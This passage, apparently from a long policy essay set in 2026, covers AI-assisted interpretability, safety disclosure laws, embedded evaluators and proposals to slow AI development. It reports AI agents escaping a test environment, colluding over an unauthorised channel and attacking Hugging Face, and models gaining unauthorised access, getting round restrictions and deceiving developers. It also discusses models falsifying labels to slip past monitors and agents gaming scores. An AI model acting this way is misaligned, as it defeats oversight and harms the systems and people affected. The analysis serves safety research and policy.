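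The earlier table of required paces uses fixed arrival dates, and somebody who expects very powerful AI in December 2027 has probably already allowed for AI speeding up its own development. If so, a 2.2-fold speed-up starting now would fall short of the 3.3 to 8.3 times that interpretability needs by then, but would be within the 1.7 to 4.2 times needed for December 2028.

### What would give interpretability the advantage?

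Automation would favour interpretability most if researchers could check more interpretability results automatically. A program can already test whether an intervention changes a model's answer as predicted, or whether an auditor has named a planted flaw. Capabilities developers have long had plenty of automatic checks, which may be one reason AI has helped them so much. If better checks let AI speed up 80% of interpretability work, and capabilities work still doubled in speed, interpretability's relative gain would rise from 1.1 to 1.8.

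But agents will pursue whatever score they are given, even a bad one. The explanation score that failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones would be a bad target, because an agent could score well with thousands of features that each detect a single word. People would have to keep some tests hidden from the agents, as Tan and colleagues did, and replace any test that agents learn to pass without finding anything useful.

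Many interpretability tasks can also run in parallel. If a person took ten minutes to examine each of GPT-2 XL's neurons, the job would take 51,200 hours, or about 26 working years. At an assumed five cents per neuron, AI could do it for about $15,000, and thousands of copies could work at once. Working in parallel helps Cammarata's plan to map a network neuron by neuron more than it helps research in which each discovery depends on the last. Capability researchers run experiments in parallel too, but they eventually have to train a large model and wait for it to finish.

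Agents also need compute, so interpretability won't gain much if capability teams take all of it. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If interpretability had 1% of them, it would have about 300 agents, more than twice the roughly 120 full-time people in the September 2025 tally. In the week Anthropic sampled, the share of safety compute that went to AI-driven work was about twice the share for other research compute. This suggests that safety research isn't inherently harder to hand over to agents, though the data covers only one week and interpretability may differ from safety research as a whole.

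### Can people trust machine-made explanations?

A language model's explanation can be convincing but wrong, and nobody will read 300,000 labels closely. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) proposes two tests of a label. One checks whether the neuron responds to all texts that mention the concept and only those. The other checks whether the neuron affects how the model handles the concept. For the city neuron, a researcher would check its response to unfamiliar cities and other proper names, then change its activity to see whether the model treated cities differently.

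Atkinson and Feucht also report Huang's criticism that many high-scoring explanations are extremely vague. Huang and his colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. A program would make clear whether "Maria" counts, though it would be hard to write one that recognises sarcasm.

Researchers can also test an explainer on cases where they know the answer. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method that summarises the phrases that activate a component and then checks the summary on newly written text. Its inventors built artificial components that respond to known subjects, and SASC identified 88% of them. It identified about 67% when they added a lot of noise or gave it a narrower set of texts to learn from. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the choice of texts inflated the results. Real neurons may also be much messier than the artificial components,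 so SASC's success rate is probably lower than 88% in practice.

Another AI system can check a complete study by rerunning its code. MechEvalAgent usually gave more detailed and specific reasons for its verdicts than human experts did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. Journals and funders could therefore ask for an automatic rerun of every interpretability paper. This would catch missing code and wrong numbers, but a reproducible study can still draw the wrong conclusion from its experiment.

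Deliberate deception is a harder problem. When GPT-4 was used to explain GPT-2 XL, it was far more capable than the smaller model, and nobody had reason to think it would mislead researchers to protect that model. A company studying its most capable model has no stronger model to explain it. The company may use a copy of the same model, as the natural language autoencoder does, but if the original has learned to hide something, the copy may hide it too. Using an older model that people have more reason to trust would avoid this, but weaker models tend to write worse explanations.

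The explainer and the simulator might also share a private code, as the two halves of a natural language autoencoder could. Bills and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by asking people which explanations they preferred, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. Using explainer and simulator models from different companies would make a private code less likely.

Spot checks by people are much better at catching careless mistakes than at catching sabotage. If a model labels 300,000 neurons and gets 1% of them wrong at random, a person who checks 300 labels has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the model instead falsifies only the ten labels that would reveal a dangerous tendency, the same check has about a 1% chance of finding any of them.

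Companies can also monitor the agents themselves. Anthropic passes every action of the agents on that platform through a monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 during August. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. This may stop an agent that tries to break into a server, but a false label looks like ordinary work. People would do better to spend their limited time on the labels that matter most for safety. They could have several unrelated models describe the same neurons, examine every case where the descriptions disagree, and test the important labels by intervention even when the models agree.

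## Would mandatory disclosure of safety practices help?

People outside an AI company can check very little of its interpretability work, because they seldom know which tests it ran. Amodei's disclosure rule would make companies publish those tests along with their other safety practices, but it would not require them to scan their models with an "AI MRI". Amodei writes that this practice is so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". A legislature could order companies to scan every model for deception, but it could not yet tell them which method to use or how many deceptive models the method is allowed to miss.

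His position has since become more demanding. In June 2025 he called for a federal transparency standard and opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. That September Anthropic backed California's disclosure bill, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he wrote a year later, mainly argues for slower development, but it also calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, so that outsiders can examine what the companies do as well as read about it.

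### How a published report could lead to more research

Amodei expects disclosure to help companies learn from each other and show which ones are behaving more responsibly, which would encourage a "race to the top". Companies can learn from each other without public pressure, since a researcher can read about a rival's method and try it the next day. The race takes longer because outsiders have to compare the companies, and then somebody the companies care about has to act on the comparison. Managers also have to respond by giving interpretability more staff or compute, even though writing a better report would be easier.

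| Step | Evidence that it is happening |
|---|---|
| Companies learn from one another | A company adopts a method after a rival describes it |
| Outsiders compare companies | Independent readers rank the same reports in much the same order |
| Reputation and sales reward the better company | Customers, recruits or investors choose it because of the ranking |
| Budgets follow | Interpretability's share of staff or compute rises |

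If the comparison, the reward and the budget increase each had a 60% chance of happening once the previous step had, the chance of all three happening would be about 22% (0.6³). The 60% is invented, but the calculation shows how a law could produce many reports and very little research. The budget increase is also the hardest step to observe, because AI companies don't publish how much of their compute goes to interpretability.

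Comparisons can even make the more careful company look worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's ordinary tests, and only the steering experiment revealed any. A rival with a similar model could have skipped that experiment, published a misbehaviour rate of 0% and looked safer. Readers therefore need to know which tests each company ran before they compare results.

### What the laws require

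California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main requirements apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. By the earlier rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

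The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When a company releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. It must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, but those reports aren't public.

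The law never mentions interpretability. A company could study nothing but its models' outputs and still comply in full.

SB 53 could nevertheless make a voluntary promise about interpretability enforceable, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If a company's framework promised that auditors would examine every new model's activations before release, skipping the examination would be a violation. But the risk of a penalty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework. The company can also withdraw a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

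The $1 million penalty is tiny. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Publicity and other lawsuits probably matter more. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The rules on incidents could both encourage and discourage interpretability work. Companies must report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Interpretability tools could help them decide whether a model was deceiving anyone or had merely misunderstood its instructions. But the 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. A company with better tools will discover more incidents that it has to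 report, which gives companies a slight incentive not to look for them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. A March 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

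New York may be able to make its requirements more specific over time. A new office within the state's financial regulator will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also contains a section on rulemaking. If those powers are broad enough, officials could ask companies which internal tools they used and how they tested them, without waiting for a new law.

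Illinois has gone further by requiring audits from 2028 under SB 315. An auditor can ask for the experiment behind a claim, which a reader of a system card can't do. California's legislature considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped the plan. A California Assembly analysis describes the resulting bill as "very light-touch".

The European Union relies more on reports to officials. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and reduce any systemic risks. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model, but they need to publish at most a summary. The code lists transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, and leaves companies considerable choice of methods. European officials may therefore learn more about a model than the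 Californian public does, but researchers at rival companies cannot learn from the full reports because they do not see them.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would add independent audits at the federal level. It would also require model cards, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

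Progress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The bill would also put the matters covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control. If Congress passed a weakened version, companies might escape the Illinois audits before they began. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators have prepared their own disclosure measure, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

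Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill too. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays an October Politico report on the bill's terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

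According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also make developers publish safety plans and reports on new models, and would override some state laws on the same subjects. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is still considerably stricter than the disclosure rule Amodei proposed in 2025.

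### Has disclosure by one company changed the others?

Three major models from the second half of 2025 show what the companies disclosed before any of these laws applied in the United States.

| Company | Model | Main evidence about hidden misbehaviour in its published safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August) | Behavioural tests, and monitoring of the chain of thought |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | Behavioural tests, plus steering and other studies of activations |
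| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Tests of whether the model had the skills to evade oversight |

Only Anthropic made research on the model's internals a substantial part of its case. No law required this. Anthropic released the model on the day SB 53 was signed, three months before the law took effect.

About two months after the disclosure, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a rival company, used the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment as their main example of useful interpretability research. This is decent evidence that companies learn from one another's reports. It doesn't prove that disclosure changed DeepMind's direction, because the team had already lost confidence in sparse autoencoders, and researchers in a small field also learn from each other in conversation.

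There is less evidence that Anthropic's reports put pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic says that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence, whereas OpenAI's best-known recent finding of this kind concerns how well a reader can monitor GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI did turn to Goodfire for help with its models' internals, but safety incidents seem to have prompted this more than a year of Anthropic's system cards did. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report from IT之家 that cites The Information, describes several approaches to Goodfire in summer 2026, when OpenAI was investigating the incidents and wanted to understand its models' behaviour better.

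Public promises spread faster than methods because a company can copy a promise in one post. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Companies evidently respond to a rival's public commitments. But OpenAI's first agreements with evaluators, two months later, gave them much less access than Altman had pledged.

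### Lessons from restaurants and heart surgeons

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on research. Older disclosure rules in other industries offer some guidance, but their results are mixed.

In 1998 Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores improved and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard argument for disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with better data. Southern California had a very large salmonella outbreak before the grades appeared, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. Illness fell just as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed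 their grading, so the grades do not appear to have caused the 20% fall.

Restaurant grades were also easier to use than AI safety reports are. A diner sees one letter on the door, understands it and can walk to the next restaurant. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and most customers choose a model for its price and abilities. If even a letter grade had no clear effect on illness, AI companies' reports will probably need experts to turn them into something a customer or journalist can use.

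Disclosure can be gamed, as happened with report cards on heart surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for surgeons or hospitals, providers responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and outcomes became worse for sicker ones. AI companies could similarly protect a published score by choosing easier tests or by not testing for the problems they most expect to find. Surgeons' results could at least be adjusted for how ill their patients were, but nobody knows how to adjust a safety score for how deceptive a model is.

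### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outsiders have tested AI models for years without working inside the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine internal material as well as the model. This access could help interpretability directly, because the weights, checkpoints and training data of frontier models are what outside researchers most lack. Embedding evaluators also avoids the difficulty Amodei sees with mandated scans, since a good evaluator can choose a method for each model without a legislature having to specify it.

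OpenAI let outside evaluators review its system for monitoring its AI agents in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't confirmed this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot was a good way to find faults, but it gave outsiders little information for comparing OpenAI with other companies.

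In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Only Goodfire's work focuses on interpretability. Its researchers will use their own software to examine models' internal computation during training, looking for known risks and unexpected behaviour. IT之家 reports that Goodfire calls this "model forensics". The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to fix problems. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds.

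Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, but its terms are the vaguest of the four, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research has published much more detail, which Mowshowitz quotes. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm.

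Those are fairly good rules for publication, and Goodfire would be more useful to outsiders if it adopted something similar. Transluce works under stricter limits. Its first assessment lasts six weeks, and it cannot tell the public about results from models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the most important models for interpretability, since a dangerous tendency could appear in them months before a public release.

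Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

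Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The main limits are in the published terms, so the criticism doesn't depend on trusting the researchers, who may have grievances, or Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

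The missing access matters less for some interpretability work than for a general audit. A researcher who wants to trace a flaw to its origin needs the checkpoints and training data far more than access to Slack. Talking to employees would still help the researcher decide where to look, because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Von Arx puts it.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. It turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, reportedly because its managers thought it could be worth more with several AI developers as customers. That decision is probably good for the field, since methods that Goodfire tests at OpenAI could later help other companies. But a business that hopes to sell to every major developer has a reason not to embarrass any of them. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.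 Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire may therefore speed up interpretability at OpenAI considerably without giving the public much of a check on OpenAI.

### What would a useful report contain?

The simplest objection to disclosure is that companies will tick boxes. A system card might state that researchers searched a model for hidden motives and found none. How reassuring that is depends on how often the search would have found a motive if there had been one. If the method never raises a false alarm,

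chance of a hidden motive after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the share of hidden motives that the method detects. Suppose that *p* is 10%. With a detection rate of 13%, about what the natural language autoencoder achieved per attempt in the hardest auditing game, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.8%. With a detection rate of 80%, it falls to 2.2%. Two companies could publish the same reassuring sentence when one had learned almost nothing and the other had learned a lot.

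A disclosure rule would therefore do more good if it required companies to report how well their methods found planted flaws, including the number of misses and false alarms. This would also make the reports easier to compare. Companies could still improve their figures by planting flaws that were easy to find, just as surgeons chose healthier patients, so somebody else should choose the flaws. An embedded evaluator could do this with little need to publish sensitive details.

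Reporting these figures need not take much of a large team's research time. If three people spent two weeks on the interpretability results for each of ten releases a year, that would be 60 person-weeks, or about 3% of the working time of a team of 40. The same work would take about a third of the time of a team of four, and their company might find it easier to stop the research than to report on it. The rule could reduce this risk by letting small teams test a method once and cite the result until the method or the type of model changed substantially.

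Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. SB 53 lets companies redact what they must to protect them, but a company has to describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years. A company that hopes to sell its methods will probably redact a lot. But it can publish a detection rate without publishing the method, much as a drug maker can report a trial without revealing how it manufactures the drug. Rivals would learn less from this than from a full description, but outsiders could still compare the companies. CNA reports that AI companies also fear that embedded evaluators may take what they see to a competitor.

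Amodei's original objection to mandating particular tests still looks sound. Suppose that in 2024, when sparse autoencoders seemed the most promising tool, a legislature had required every company to train them on its frontier models and reach a minimum explanation score. Companies might have spent $150 million per model, by the earlier estimate, to satisfy a measure that hardly distinguishes some trained networks from random ones. Researchers who wanted to try something else would have had to compete for staff and compute with work the law required.

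The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by regulating the result instead of the method. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted independent verification of AI, praises the bill because it does not require one particular testing method. Licensed organisations would compete to verify that companies had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and the government could revoke an organisation's licence if its work was inadequate. Competition may help methods to improve, but verifiers could also compete for business by being lenient. Catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to rely on for judging verifiers, but the government could test each verifier before renewing its licence by giving it a set of models with planted flaws. If one method kept finding flaws that the others missed, legislators would have some basis for requiring it.

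## Can slowing AI capabilities buy time?

Most of the proposals so far aim to speed up interpretability research. Another approach is to delay very powerful AI, so that the same research has more time to finish. In April 2025 Amodei hoped that restricting exports of AI chips to China would provide this time. By late 2026 he also wanted AI companies to slow down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some of their own work.

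### What an extra year is worth

The earlier calculation divided the work left by the time available. A delay adds to the time:

required pace = years of work at the expected pace ÷ (years available + years of delay)

With Amodei's original figures, 5 to 10 years of work and two years in which to do it, this gives:

| Delay | Pace needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 to 5 times |
| One year | 1.7 to 3.3 times |
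| Two years | 1.25 to 2.5 times |

Two extra years halve the required pace, and the first year reduces it more than the second. Measured from today, if very powerful AI would otherwise arrive in December 2027, a one-year delay also roughly halves the required pace, from 3.3–8.3 times to 1.7–4.2 times.

The formula counts a month of delay as a month of ordinary interpretability research. The month would be worth less if researchers ran out of interesting models to study or had to wait for better AI assistants. It would be worth more if the company moved people from the paused work to interpretability.

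### The security buffer

Amodei hoped to gain time, which he called a "security buffer", by keeping advanced chips from China. Developers need huge numbers of these chips to train the most powerful models, so the United States and its allies should reach each level of capability first if China can't get them. They could then delay building the most powerful AI, use part of their lead to work on interpretability and other protections, and still build it first. Amodei believed that well-enforced export controls could provide a lead of one or two years. Without controls, he expected both sides to reach the most powerful AI at the same time, and thought competition would then make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

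A rough calculation shows how large an advantage in chips this takes. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. A country with *k* times less computing power would then have to wait until the cost had fallen by a factor of *k*:

lag in years = ln *k* ÷ ln 4

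A country with half the computing power lags by six months, one with a quarter lags by a year, and one with a sixteenth lags by two years. But the country's supply of chips may grow during the lag. If the supply doubles every year, ln 4 becomes ln 8, so a country with a quarter of the computing power lags by only eight months, and a two-year lag requires a 64-fold disadvantage in computing power. This estimate leaves out talent and stolen secrets, but it suggests that slightly leaky controls could remove much of the buffer.

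The lead is shorter than Amodei hoped. Mathur reports that Amodei now puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. Using half of that lead to slow down would give researchers three to six more months. In the December 2027 case, six months would lower the required pace to between 2.2 and 5.6 times, and three months would lower it only to between 2.7 and 6.7 times. The lead could also end abruptly if a company published the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, because anyone with enough chips could then run it and remove its safeguards.

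Mowshowitz is more optimistic. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the worry is that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further themselves. Catching up can be easier than leading, partly because a follower can train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called *distillation*. If Chinese developers rely on this, an American slowdown would slow them too.

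Chip controls therefore protect only part of the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants limits on chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. Stealing a model's weights would erase the lead in that model at once, even if China could buy few chips. Anthropic's recent work on securing its weights helps preserve the buffer, even though it isn't interpretability research.

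Political support for the controls is not secure. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei is asking Congress to pass three bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), which suggests he finds the current rules inadequate. Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls.

Chip controls might even backfire, because a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has more reason to buy Chinese ones, and its orders help domestic chipmakers improve. Limits on chipmaking equipment are one way to counter this. Also, if very powerful AI arrives before 2030, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2035 will be too late to use up the buffer. The objection is much stronger against a plan to hold AI back for a decade by controlling chips.

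### Would the leader spend its lead?

In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down to reduce risk, even within democratic countries, because AI is so valuable. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. If so, interpretability researchers would have to make a lot of progress before a slowdown gave them more time.

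He changed his mind because of how AI agents had behaved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR found about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

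In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this as one of his two reasons for a slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models safer. He had hoped to gain about that much time from export controls alone.

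Anthropic's record on giving up a lead is mixed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Mowshowitz notes that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks.

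A company may also have less time to slow down than its country's lead suggests. Mathur reports that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic waited six months on its own, the United States might still be ahead of China, but OpenAI could be ahead of Anthropic and under no obligation to wait.

### What the companies held back in 2026

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
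|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Parts of its work on Astra, two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Its safeguards had to keep up with more capable models |
| August | Anthropic | Some model testing | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | An agent got round internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot |
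| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, until at least January | It wanted better security and alignment first |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. The slowdown was partial, since reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, is only one stage of development, and OpenAI continued training on a smaller scale while its largest run was on hold. OpenAI also hoped to build further models on the base of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

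Anthropic kept releasing products too. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. But by the end of that month, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

On 30 November Amodei also announced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. He recommends a law setting the period at 60 to 90 days for everyone.

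*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures buy. The table adds Lifland's median estimates to the earlier calculation, for the case where very powerful AI would otherwise arrive in December 2027.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Pace interpretability then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days | 3.3 to 8.3 times |
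| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | 3.1 to 7.7 times |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 3.5 to 5 months | About 2.5 to 6.2 times |

In the first result, a six-week delay in training postpones very powerful AI by much less than the six weeks assumed earlier. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so the company could prepare improvements for the training run before it started. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the postponement. A waiting period postpones very powerful AI for longer because it applies to every new model, although researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

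These estimates are very uncertain. Those for waiting periods refer to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and the longest delay assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The effect also depends on how much of a company's progress comes from AI's help. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. Waiting before using new models would have little effect on that investment.

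### Did interpretability get the time?

The Indian Express reports that Amodei named interpretability as one of the things pacing AI development would leave more time for, along with alignment, testing and running the companies more carefully. He also conceded in his September essay that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

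The companies have said little about interpretability in describing how they used the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes securing its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, extending its monitoring and running smaller experiments to see how models behaved. Mathur reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. Some of these people may work on interpretability, since it contributes to both alignment and monitoring. But the most concrete result Anthropic has announced is finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues.

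Anthropic's response to its cyber incidents followed a similar pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside its permitted targets. These tests are a sensible precaution, but they do not examine the model's internals.

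Reassigning staff could matter more than the delay. Suppose ten of the reassigned people joined an interpretability team of 40 and could start work at once. With the earlier λ of 0.75, the team would work 1.25^0.75 ≈ 1.18 times as fast. Over a year, that would add about two months' worth of research, compared with the two or three days that Lifland estimates for the postponed training run. A company that wants a pause to help interpretability should therefore announce how many people it will move there, as well as how long the pause will last.

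### Slowing down together

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted to make a coordinated slowdown possible, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

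Amodei's plan has a similar aim. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the US government would have to grant an exemption, as Infobae explains. Democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. One possible limit would restrict how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei compares it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thinks it is barely achievable.

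Other AI companies were receptive. A few days earlier, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might adjust its pace, perhaps jointly with others. He acknowledged that some might refuse. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) notes that he had rejected a public call for a pause in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

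Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times treated it as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's plan gives China some reason for that suspicion, because it combines an offer to cooperate with tighter chip controls. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline wouldn't limit either country's progress, but it would give them some practice in sharing information about dangerous systems.

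Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November, would help interpretability more directly. He wants developers to agree on a capability ceiling for their models and stay below it until they can monitor the models better. One condition he suggests for going above the ceiling is an alternative to the systems that search a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Interpretability might supply that alternative, so a company that wanted to build a more capable model would have a strong reason to fund the research.

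The companies would also need a common measure of capability. One candidate is how well a model predicts text, expressed as

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

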